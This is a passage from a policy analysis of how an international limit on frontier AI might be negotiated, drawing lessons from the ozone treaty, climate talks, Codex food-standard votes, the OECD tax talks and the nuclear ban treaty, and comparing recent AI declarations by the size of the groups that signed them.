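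A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, just as a small number of companies build frontier AI. But a stolen AI model, unlike a stolen tonne of CFCs, can be copied any number of times. This also makes grace periods riskier for AI. A small country that used CFCs for ten more years added only a little to the worldwide total, but one that delayed its law against AI-assisted hacking for ten years could become a base for attacks on everyone else.

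Governments also had less at stake with CFCs, which they did not expect to give them a military advantage. The United States and China both see AI as a source of military power, so a state that suspects its rival of cheating on an AI limit has more to lose.

The ozone negotiators set limits in kilograms without having to agree on how many extra skin cancers were acceptable. They asked experts to assess the effects and tightened the limits as the evidence improved. AI negotiators could likewise begin with a capability threshold, though it would be a cruder measure than a kilogram.

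### A minimum that countries can exceed

The ozone treaty allows its parties to adopt stricter measures than it requires. If an AI treaty did too, the shared limit would be a minimum safety standard. Suppose Malawi votes for a stricter limit but loses, and the treaty lets each release add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a blackout. Malawi could still set a limit of 0.02 percentage points for models sold there. Countries that wanted the model sooner could accept the shared limit, and states wouldn't have to settle their whole disagreement at once.

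National discretion works well for harms that come from using a model domestically, such as bad medical translations. For risks that cross borders, such as cyberattacks, it is a poor substitute for a vote, because a national ban does not stop attackers abroad from using the model.

Camelli and de Mooij favour a minimum baseline in which states agree on the basic documentation and public disclosures that AI developers must provide, and each country sets the rest of its rules. A regulator in Lilongwe could then read the same safety information as one in London. This requirement would burden developers much less than a limit on what they can release.

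### Access in return for compliance

Countries that build no frontier AI can promise to prosecute misuse, report incidents and refuse to host companies avoiding the rules. Many of them want computing power and access to models in return. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons rests on a similar exchange, in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

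Governments and campaigners have begun to suggest what the AI version might include. Participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a global fund for building AI skills and capacity.

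The order of events would matter greatly, because Malawi would have little recourse if it passed its cybercrime law first and the chips never came. A clause in the ozone treaty is a useful precedent, because it gives poorer countries a formal way to report that promised money or technology has not arrived. Access to a model is also easier to take back than a new factory. After the US block on two Anthropic models in June 2026, a promise of access would be worth more with a notice period or with chips inside the country.

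If a bargain offers computing power in return for agreeing to a shared limit, a government that badly needs that power may accept a looser limit than its people would want. This is one reason to negotiate the limit before the reward.

States that buy AI can also set conditions for access to their markets. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted the power to cut off a frontier company's models in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety, to enter markets.

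### The proposals on the table

Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, propose a general treaty that many states could sign quickly, followed by separate protocols on particular problems. Under the protocol on safety, a political council would set risk thresholds, a scientific commission would estimate the risks, and an agency would write standards and monitor compliance. AI systems would fall into four tiers:

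1. Systems with negligible global risk need no common restrictions.
2. Systems with manageable risk need a licence that meets common standards.
3. Systems with tolerable risk may run only in an international laboratory.
4. Nobody may develop systems with unacceptable risk until better safeguards exist.

Separating the council from the commission is sensible because it keeps the value judgment apart from the estimate. The agency would also license and audit AI directly in countries that have no qualified body. But a core group of states could start the protocol, and these founders would probably set the first thresholds.

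Camelli and de Mooij's roadmap is less ambitious about limits but more specific about process. Over 24 months, governments would hold consultations, commission technical papers from the UN's scientific panel, discuss a first draft, revise it after regional meetings and send the result to the General Assembly. Its six annexes would include a common framework for testing frontier models. But the Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate, so states would have to give it one or negotiate elsewhere.

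In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. Less than a month before that deadline, they have not agreed. Red lines avoid arguments over small differences in probability, but a vote on what to prohibit still raises the question of who can block it.

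Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that regards AI far more capable than people as a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes "systemic risk", and require approval for those above 10²². The ban would rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

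The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council that runs the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. Other powerful states might join later. The proposal requires few parties to approve changes, so that the treaty can adapt quickly. People could keep using existing AI, so American and Chinese companies could go on selling models that India, for example, would no longer be allowed to match. Pakistan's foreign minister warned of this kind of gatekeeping.

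The two newest proposals come from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. On 23 November 2026, he called for a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade states to agree.

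A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans for a "Manchester Compact" during the country's 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the compact. Most African countries would be represented only through the African Union's single seat.

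| Proposal | Who would decide | What limit | How others would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A political council | Four tiers of risk, with boundaries still to set | An international agency and accredited national bodies |
| Camelli and de Mooij | Governments, through the UN | Shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds | A common testing framework |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Governments | Bans on some uses and behaviours | Enforcement that governments would have to design |
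| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China at first | No training above 10²⁴ operations | Tracking chips and inspecting data centres |
| Guterres's framework | UN member states | Common baselines, with no number yet | Independent oversight |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members | Human control, with no number yet | Independent experts |

Of the six proposals, only the one by Scher and colleagues gives a number, and it would let the fewest states decide. Six proposals are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense. Governments can agree on a number more easily when only two of them have to accept it, and inviting every state is easier when the text requires no one to give anything up.

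### Checking that states comply

A limit on training computation is the easiest kind to verify, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have physical access to large data centres, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips.

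The proposed treaty would let people keep small clusters outside this system, with computing power equal to at most 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations, the level at which a training run needs approval, and about four years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Someone who secretly linked a hundred such clusters, or 1,600 chips, could reach the banned level in about two weeks. Inspectors can therefore ignore a single small cluster but must be able to detect a hundred working together.

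As algorithms improve, though, 10²⁴ operations can train a more capable model each year, so a fixed limit gradually permits more dangerous models. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research for this reason, but checking what researchers think about is much harder than checking a warehouse full of chips.

Testers could check a model against a capability threshold only if they had access to it, ideally before its release. Companies would worry about leaks, and governments might refuse to let foreigners examine models they used for defence. One compromise is for an international team to run agreed tests on the developer's premises and publish only whether the model passed. A country such as Malawi would have to trust the team, and would have more reason to if some inspectors came from countries without frontier developers. Scher and colleagues emphasise independent verification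 by the United States and China, which would reassure those two governments but leave most others dependent on what those two chose to share.

States would have to derive a capability threshold from the risk they accept and verify compliance with that, because verifying a risk threshold directly is not yet realistic. Nobody can inspect a building and tell whether the yearly chance of a blackout has risen by 0.02 or 0.1 percentage points.

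### If a developer state refuses

The Express Tribune's report called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. That is a fair description of December 2026, but states that want a limit could prepare in several ways in case the two countries change their minds.

States could write a treaty that takes effect only once the most important states have joined. The Montreal Protocol on ozone needed at least 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An equivalent AI treaty might require ratification by states with two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. No state developing AI would have to restrain itself while its main rival carried on, but a refusal by the United States could keep the treaty from taking effect.

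The willing states could also adopt measures that do not need a reluctant developer state's cooperation, such as reporting incidents, prosecuting misuse and helping hospitals repair their software. These would reduce the harm from a given model without limiting what companies build.

Trade penalties are less promising for AI than the ozone case suggests. The countries in the ozone treaty produced and consumed most of the world's CFCs, so countries outside it risked losing their suppliers and customers. In AI, the most likely holdouts are the suppliers. If 150 countries boycotted a holdout's models, their hospitals and banks would lose tools they use for defence. The loss would be easier to bear if another developer state had accepted the limit and was willing to supply the boycotting countries.

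A double majority may be the best inducement other states can offer developer states, because it assures them that the other states cannot outvote them as a group. Under the rules in the example, five of the ten developer states could still have blocked Malawi's amendment. If there were only two developer states, either could have blocked it alone. Malawi might reasonably accept this blocking power in return for a first limit that stays in force until both groups agree to change it, since the current alternative is no limit and no vote.

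## Has wider participation changed international rules in other fields?

China and India could bargain over the ozone treaty because their future use of CFCs might have undone it. Fiji and Malawi rarely have such leverage, so the ozone treaty is a poor guide to what they can achieve by taking part. Since the early 1990s, small and poor countries have helped negotiate a limit on global warming, rules for trade in genetically modified crops, limits on drug residues in meat, corporate tax rules and a ban on nuclear weapons. They often changed the text, but much less often changed what powerful states did.

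### Telling influence from luck

Researchers have three main ways to find out whether a country influenced a rule. They can compare the final text with what the country asked for beforehand. They can trace the negotiation through drafts, meeting records and interviews to see who proposed a change, who resisted it and when the wording changed. They can also ask what would have happened without the country, ideally by finding an earlier round or a similar negotiation in which it was absent.

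Any of these can mislead on its own. Suppose Malawi asks for a limit of 0.02 percentage points, the first draft allows 0.1 and the treaty settles on 0.05. The limit has moved more than halfway towards Malawi's request, but if the EU had asked for 0.05 all along and would have won anyway, Malawi's request made no difference. Meeting records might show whether the EU held that position from the start or changed it after seeing Malawi's data. Interviews also help, though diplomats tend to exaggerate their victories, and the officials who run a negotiation like to describe it as inclusive.

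Studying only successes can also make coalitions look more effective than they are. If poorer countries formed coalitions in 40 negotiations and got the text changed in eight, a researcher who studied only those eight would find a coalition every time and might conclude that coalitions work, even though 32 had failed. The best-known cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened in them, so a success rate calculated from them would be unreliable.

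### The 1.5°C goal

In 2010 the members of the UN climate convention agreed to hold global warming below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. They also decided to review periodically whether that goal was adequate (IISD, 2015). The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) had wanted 1.5°C since at least 2009, when it adopted the slogan "1.5 to Stay Alive". An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2015) credits the slogan with rallying more than 100 countries, including the African bloc.

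The review let the islands argue their case with scientists present. Between 2013 and 2015, more than 70 experts met government negotiators in a "structured expert dialogue", where governments could question the scientists who wrote the latest climate assessment. The dialogue's May 2015 report, quoted in EcoEquity's *The 2C warming limit* (2015), rejected the idea of 2°C as a "guardrail" up to which everyone would be safe and suggested treating the goal as a "defence line" or "buffer zone" instead. EcoEquity, a campaign group, saw this as confirming what the islands and the poorest countries had argued for years.

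The report had no automatic effect. UNFCCC's *Report of Experts Dialogue on 2013-2015 Review Released* (2015) pointed out that the report's findings did not take precedence over the main scientific assessment. In June, Saudi Arabia and others blocked an agreement to tell the group drafting the new treaty about the dialogue's conclusions, according to Climate Action Network's *Remember the Science* (2015).

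Six months later, the Paris Agreement committed its members to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The islands had demanded "well below 1.5 degrees", according to the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*. The treaty included their 1.5°C figure, but only as the more aspirational half of the goal. Benjamin and Thomas (2019), in *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, call its inclusion the result of a long struggle led by AOSIS and report that it surprised many observers.

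The strongest rival explanation is that states gave up little by accepting 1.5°C, because the goal did not oblige any particular country to cut its emissions by any particular amount. The United States and the EU both backed it in the last days of the Paris talks, as part of a coalition that the Marshall Islands had helped to organise. The same package met a US demand that the treaty's article on climate damage not be a basis for liability or compensation. Rich states may have accepted the goal in return for this protection against claims. Even so, the island states had proposed 1.5°C when the large emitters preferred 2°C, and it is hard to see who else would have kept it in the negotiations for six years.

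The text had some later effects. At the Paris conference, governments asked for a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. The report appeared in 2018 and found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to limit warming to that level. Many countries then adopted net-zero targets close to that date. In 2025 the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C as the treaty's main temperature goal.

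But global emissions kept rising, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen since 2015, although cheap solar panels and batteries account for part of the drop. AOSIS's *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026), a response to a UN report on overshooting the 1.5°C limit, was still arguing in September 2026 that governments could not abandon it.

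### The 1995 dispute over the value of a life

The value of a statistical life, which rises with income, caused an unusually bitter argument in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. No earlier international rule covered how to use it. For the panel's 1995 assessment, economists reviewed studies of what climate change would cost. Those studies valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and a death in a poor one at roughly a tenth of that. The economists estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause total damage worth 1.5% to 2% of world output.

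Suppose warming kills 10,000 people in rich countries and 90,000 in poor ones. Valuing each death at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones gives losses of $15 billion and $13.5 billion, so poor countries have 90% of the deaths but less than half of the damage. If every death is valued at $1.5 million, the total rises from $28.5 billion to $150 billion, and much more expensive cuts in emissions become worthwhile.

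The Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, publicised the figures and lobbied governments. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other delegations rejecting the calculations, and several developing countries objected when governments met to approve the summary for policymakers. The panel's procedure determined what the critics could achieve, because governments approve the summary line by line and by consensus, but chapter authors control their own text.

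The governments wrote into the final summary that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. They also noted that virtually all the studies had assigned lower values to lives in developing countries than in developed ones. The authors kept their figures in the chapter and objected to the summary. They argued that they were reporting what people could and would pay to reduce risks, not judging anyone's worth.

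Campaigners in a rich country probably started the dispute, which is the best reason to doubt that poor countries' participation mattered. But the campaigners could not vote on the summary, and without objections from governments the authors would have had little reason to accept a change. The effect on economic practice was modest. Some of the economists involved soon published estimates that gave more weight to losses among poor people, but the US Environmental Protection Agency's updated estimate of climate damage in 2023 still used lower values for deaths in countries with lower incomes.

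### Genetically modified seeds and grain

No global treaty governed trade in genetically modified organisms in the early 1990s. Developing countries secured a clause in the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity that called on its members to consider one, and negotiations began in 1996. Most developing countries formed the Like-Minded Group, with Ethiopia's Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher as its main spokesman. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay instead sided with Australia, Canada and the United States in the Miami Group of crop exporters.

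The Like-Minded Group wanted exporters to get an importing country's consent before shipping any living modified organism, including grain. It also wanted importers to be able to refuse a product without scientific proof of harm, to consider its effects on farmers' livelihoods, and to claim compensation if something went wrong. At a meeting in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, the six exporters refused a compromise that the other groups were willing to accept, and the talks collapsed.

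Colombia's environment minister, Juan Mayr, restarted the negotiations in a different format. Each of five negotiating groups sent a few speakers to a round table, so the Like-Minded Group spoke as often as the EU. Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in January 2000.

| What the Like-Minded Group wanted | What the protocol provides |
|---|---|
| Consent before the first shipment of seeds | Yes |
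| The same consent procedure for grain | No, but importers may regulate grain under their own laws, and shipments must carry a "may contain" notice |
| A right to refuse when the science is uncertain | Yes |
| Consideration of social and economic effects | Yes, if consistent with other treaties |
| Rules on liability | Postponed, and then adopted in a separate treaty in 2010 |

The main rival explanation is European influence. As European consumers turned against genetically modified food in the late 1990s, the EU moved closer to the Like-Minded Group, and its market was too large for exporters to ignore. But African states had proposed a detailed text centred on prior consent before European opinion hardened. Most likely, developing countries supplied much of the content of the rules, and the EU supplied much of the pressure to accept them.

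More than 170 states have joined the protocol, and many passed biosafety laws with international funding. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia have not joined, and trade in genetically modified maize and soybeans continued to grow. Several African governments remained wary of modified crops, though they may have worried as much about losing European customers as about the protocol.

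### Votes on hormones in meat

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies run jointly, sets international food standards. These include maximum residue limits, which cap how much of a drug may remain in meat. Countries don't have to adopt Codex standards, but World Trade Organization (WTO) rules have used them as a benchmark since 1995. A country with a stricter limit may therefore have to justify it scientifically in a trade dispute. The Commission normally works by consensus, but it can adopt a standard by a simple majority of the votes cast.

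In July 1995 it considered limits for five growth hormones. There was no Codex limit, and the European Community had banned hormone-treated beef, including imports. European countries proposed adjourning the debate until after a scientific conference. The United States and other exporters wanted a decision. The report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission lists how each country voted on that motion, and on a similar one about bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk. Grouped by region, the votes to adjourn, to continue and to abstain were:

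| Region | Growth hormones | Milk hormone |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2 – 7 – 4 | 4 – 10 – 4 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 2 – 12 – 0 | 4 – 9 – 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 – 6 – 1 | 0 – 6 – 1 |
| Europe (with Cyprus and Turkey), the US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Israel | 24 – 6 – 0 | 25 – 6 – 0 |
| Total | 28 – 31 – 5 | 33 – 31 – 6 |

The countries in the last group voted 24 to 6 to adjourn the hormone debate, but Africa, Asia and Latin America voted 25 to 4 to continue, so the debate went on. The Commission then adopted the limits in a secret ballot by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. Wider participation therefore changed the result, producing international limits for a practice that Europe wanted to keep banned.

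Underrepresented countries were divided. Algeria and Kenya voted with Europe on the hormones, while Ghana, Nigeria and Tanzania voted with the United States. On the milk hormone, Cameroon and Guinea, which had not recorded a vote on the first motion, supported adjournment. Without their two votes, the result would have been a tie. The Commission has never adopted a limit for the milk hormone.

### Ractopamine, 69 to 67

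Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Countries set their own rules for it, and the EU and China did not allow it. The Codex Commission's expert committee assessed the drug in 2004 and 2006 and recommended limits, including 10 parts per billion in muscle. That is stricter than the US limit of 50 parts per billion for pork, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*.

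China objected that the experts had not properly considered lungs and other organs, which many Chinese people eat. It submitted new studies, which the experts analysed in 2010. They estimated that people's likely intake was about half the safe level and that residues in lungs did not indicate a health concern, according to the 2011 session report reproduced by the University of Reading (2011). China did not accept these findings. The EU relied on its own food agency's criticism of the data and wanted the Commission to consider consumers' concerns.

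A group of 11 members, including Ghana, South Africa and Tunisia, failed to find a compromise. Alemanno and Capodieci (2012) report in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* that members voted 68 to 59 in 2011, with 9 abstentions, against deciding the matter at that session. The next year Ghana asked for a vote and the EU wanted it to be secret, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). Members agreed by 68 to 64 to go ahead, then adopted the limits by 69 to 67. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports that 7 members abstained from the vote on adoption.

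If a single supporter had voted no, the result would have been a 68–68 tie and the limits would have failed. A two-thirds rule would have required 91 votes. The ballot was secret, so it is impossible to say exactly how poorer countries voted. The Cattle Site's *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Residue Levels for Beef* (2012) names Ghana, Costa Rica and the Philippines among the supporters. In 2011 the EU cast 27 votes for its members. If it did so again and all 27 were against, the other countries voted 69 to 40 in favour, and some of those 40 were almost certainly developing countries.

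Members split similarly in 2023, when they adopted limits for zilpaterol, a related drug, by 88 votes to 49. Senegal argued against a footnote that would have made it easier to reject the standard, while Algeria, Botswana and Tunisia recorded reservations, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023).

Trade explains many of these positions at least as well as views about risk do. In *Industrial meat in Canada, growth promoters, and the struggle over international food*, Smythe (2024) observed that South American food exporters often side with the United States, and countries that depend on the European market often side with the EU. Participation can also be shallow. CSIS's *Bringing Global Food Safety Standards to Local Food Systems* found that low- and middle-income countries still seldom lead the Commission's work.

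### Winning a vote and losing the market

The limits on hormones and ractopamine did not open the markets that exporters wanted. The United States and Canada won a WTO case against the EU's hormone ban, and in 1999 the WTO authorised them to retaliate, but the EU kept the ban. The EU eventually settled with them by allowing in more hormone-free beef without duty.

Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reports that European ministers deplored the narrow majority in the ractopamine vote. They kept their import ban, and China and Russia did not adopt the standard either. Smythe notes that nobody brought a WTO case, probably because the hormone dispute had shown that winning might achieve little. Canada had voted for the limit, but most pig farmers in western Canada stopped using ractopamine so they could keep their foreign customers. Brazil, which had also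 supported the limit, later banned the drug for the same reason.

Taiwan did move towards the standard. Alemanno and Capodieci note that in August 2012 it announced plans to allow some ractopamine in imported beef. The United States had been pressing Taiwan over beef for years, so the Codex vote may only have made a concession easier to defend.

The vote also led the EU to pay more attention to countries it had taken for granted. The draft conclusions in the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) proposed approaching other governments well before any controversial decision to explain the EU's position and gather support. When each country has one vote and two votes can decide the outcome, large powers have a reason to seek support from countries such as Malawi.

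### A seat in the tax talks

For half a century, a small group of rich countries used the OECD to write the main international rules for taxing multinational companies. From 2016 a new body, the Inclusive Framework, let other countries join the negotiations on an "equal footing". By 2020 it had 137 members, compared with 37 in the OECD.

Corlin Christensen, Hearson and Randriamanalina (2020), in *At the Table, Off the Menu?*, interviewed 48 participants to find out what this had changed. They identified four routes by which lower-income countries had some success:

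- association with the efforts of a more powerful state
- anticipation of their needs by OECD officials
- collaboration with other countries in a coalition
- expert negotiators whom others respected personally

Attendance records for 2015 to 2019 show that countries outside both the OECD and the G20 made up 67% of the membership but sent only 11% of the people at technical meetings. Small delegations faced much the same obstacles of cost, pace and language as in the AI talks, and one negotiator described reading papers on the plane. But low attendance does not always mean that a country was excluded. The researchers also found that many governments had joined for technical help or prestige, or because the EU had pressed them to, and did not intend to influence the rules.

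Tracing particular decisions showed that some claims of influence were wrong. Several resource-rich countries wanted to tax mineral exports using publicly quoted prices, so that a mining company could not cut its tax bill by selling copper cheaply to its own subsidiary in a tax haven. The OECD added a version of this method to its guidelines, and OECD officials and an African tax organisation presented that as a success for developing countries. Interviews suggested that Argentina and other large emerging economies had done most of the pushing, before most African delegates arrived. The final version was also too complicated to be useful to a small tax office.

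In 2018 African delegates had a clearer success. The OECD preferred a method of dividing profits between a company and its foreign branches that tends to favour the country where the company is headquartered. When a working group was about to approve new guidance, African officials jointly withheld their consent. They secured a sentence confirming that the guidance did not extend the method to countries that had not adopted it.

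This episode comes close to a natural experiment, because a small developed country had raised the same objection earlier, found itself outnumbered and given up. The difference this time was that a group of countries refused to agree. The sentence had some value to African governments, which expected richer countries to cite the guidance in future treaty negotiations. A sceptic could still call it a minor concession, since it only preserved the position of countries that had already rejected the method.

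They had less success with the biggest decision. In October 2021 most members agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, although African tax officials had asked for at least 20%. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not sign up. A companion plan would let countries tax more of the profits that the largest companies earn from their residents, but it needs a treaty that has not taken effect. Dozens of countries have introduced the minimum tax, but in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt US-owned companies from the tax's main provisions after the Trump administration threatened retaliation.

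African governments had by then turned to the United Nations, where they have more votes. In November 2023 a committee of the General Assembly voted 125 to 48, with 9 abstentions, to begin work on a UN tax convention. Most of the countries that voted against were rich. Negotiations started in 2025, and the United States walked out of the first meeting. At a later session in Nairobi, the draft article on which countries may tax what was a single sentence, according to the Global Alliance for Tax Justice's *Where Does the Nairobi Session of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations Take*. The majority could start the talks by outvoting the OECD countries, but it cannot make them share the tax revenue.

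### A ban without the states that have the weapons

The 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but sets no deadline and does not prohibit the five recognised nuclear powers from having nuclear weapons. Many states without such weapons were frustrated by decades of slow progress and supported three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war in 2013 and 2014. They then used their majority in the General Assembly to start negotiations that no nuclear power could veto.

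In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect in January 2021. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, and none has joined.

Participation clearly affected the treaty's text. States and communities that had suffered from nuclear tests pressed for duties to help victims and clean up contaminated land, and the treaty includes both. But Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, together with an international campaign, did much of the organising, so the poorest countries were not solely responsible for the result.

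No nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of the treaty, and all nine have continued to modernise their arsenals. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, though many already had similar ethical policies. Supporters expect the stigma to work slowly, as they believe it did with the 1997 ban on landmines, which influenced some states that never joined. That precedent has looked weaker since 2025, when five European countries that feared Russia decided to leave the landmine treaty.

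### What made the difference

| Case | Coalition | Way to block or decide | What powerful states wanted from the others | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C goal | Over 100 countries | Consensus | A climate deal with everyone in it | New goal, but emissions still rose |
| Value of a life | Several developing countries | Line-by-line approval | An agreed summary | New wording, same figures |
| Biosafety | Most developing countries | Consensus | Predictable rules for exports | Consent for seeds but not for grain |
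| Meat residues | Divided | Simple majority | Votes | New limits that major importers ignored |
| Tax guidance, 2018 | African tax officials | Consensus | Agreed guidance | One protective sentence |
| Nuclear ban | 122 countries | Majority | Very little | A ban that binds only its members |

Coalitions seem to help, and the tax guidance is the best evidence because the same objection had failed when no coalition backed it. But a coalition is not enough by itself, since the largest one in the table had the least effect on the states it most wanted to change. Underrepresented countries can also decide a result when they are divided. In the Codex votes, no bloc of poor countries won, but the result depended on how individual poor countries voted.

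Scientific backing made proposals harder to dismiss. The expert dialogue helped the island states answer claims that 2°C of warming was safe, although Saudi Arabia was still able to keep the dialogue's conclusions out of the treaty talks for a time. In the ractopamine dispute, the experts' assessment helped the exporters, but it could not settle whether governments should also consider animal welfare or consumer preferences, and the EU continued to object on those grounds.

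Consensus gives each country a veto, which is most useful to countries that want to stop something. It let African tax officials refuse a text, developing countries rewrite a summary, and six crop exporters halt the biosafety talks for a year. Majority voting lets poorer countries create rules over the objections of powerful states, though those states then decide whether to follow them. Poorer countries have won such votes on meat residues, the nuclear ban and the mandate for a UN tax convention.

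Whether countries and producers follow an international rule depends largely on what they stand to lose. Canadian farmers gave up ractopamine because China and Russia could refuse their pork, regardless of the Codex limit. Nuclear powers lose nothing comparable by ignoring Austria and Kiribati on the nuclear ban. If the United States and China rejected a limit on frontier AI, they could ignore it just as easily unless its supporters included large markets or mineral exporters willing to use their leverage.

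## Has wider participation changed AI rules so far?

No international limit on frontier AI exists yet, so AI has no close equivalent to the Codex votes on meat. But since 2024, groups ranging from nine governments to 163 national delegations have produced joint declarations on AI, and the differences between them give some idea of what changes when more countries take part. The longer processes that produced the UN's AI bodies and the EU's code of practice also left earlier proposals or drafts that can be compared with the results.

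### Seven texts compared

People who prefer small groups often predict that talks will shift from catastrophic risk towards development and access to technology as more countries join. The table compares seven texts from groups of different sizes. None is legally binding, and governments did not have to agree on the UN Dialogue's summary.

| Text | Who took part | Limit on risk | Testing | Access and capacity |
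|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU, including the US but not China | Aims to identify thresholds for severe risks | Supports evaluation of models | Wants to share benefits and narrow digital divides |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 states, including China but not the US or Britain | None | Nothing specific | Lists access to AI as its first priority |
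| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 states, including the US and China | None | Voluntary initiatives | Voluntary initiatives |
| UN Dialogue summary, July 2026 | 163 national delegations, with two co-chairs writing | None | Not among its four areas of convergence | Investment in infrastructure, skills and institutions |
| Finnish and Norwegian call, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 states and of the European Commission | Mentions capability thresholds but sets none | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | Expertise and trusted evaluation for every region |
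| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies at first | None | Comparable evaluations, partly by outsiders | Evaluation methods that more regions can use |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | More than 250 people from governments, companies and civil society | None reported | Participants wanted stronger institutions to manage AI risks | More investment in the Global South |

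The Seoul statement went furthest on limits, since its signatories at least said they would identify some. The strongest text on testing is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched. It calls for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. But it calls on companies to put these requirements in their own safety protocols, so each company would be binding itself. It also suggests exploring an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but does not specify who would choose the thresholds.

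Signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format (full text in Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The developers among them promised to build shutdown mechanisms into their models, but agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". CeSIA, a French safety group, said the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

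Nearly ten times as many governments backed the New Delhi declaration, but it committed them to less. The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that the declaration made no concrete commitments to regulate AI and that critics found it too generic to protect the public.

These texts seem at first to support the prediction. Bridgetown is hard to rank because its attendance figure counts people instead of governments. Of the other six, the three with the fewest governments all concentrate on severe risks from frontier models, and none of the three with the most do. If the number of governments had nothing to do with content, this split would happen by chance one time in 20.

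That calculation treats the texts as independent, which they are not. The Paris Call cites the company commitments made at Seoul and the Finnish and Norwegian call, and Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both of the later texts. Deciding what a text "concentrates on" also takes some judgment. The Seoul statement, for example, has a section on inclusion.

### Did size change the content, or content the size?

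Fewer countries sign a demanding text. If France had added one of Seoul's unfinished thresholds to the Paris Call, some of the nine governments might have stayed away, and India would probably have lost far more signatures by doing the same in New Delhi. The texts of the widely signed declarations therefore don't show whether they are weak because many countries took part, or whether many countries signed because they were weak.

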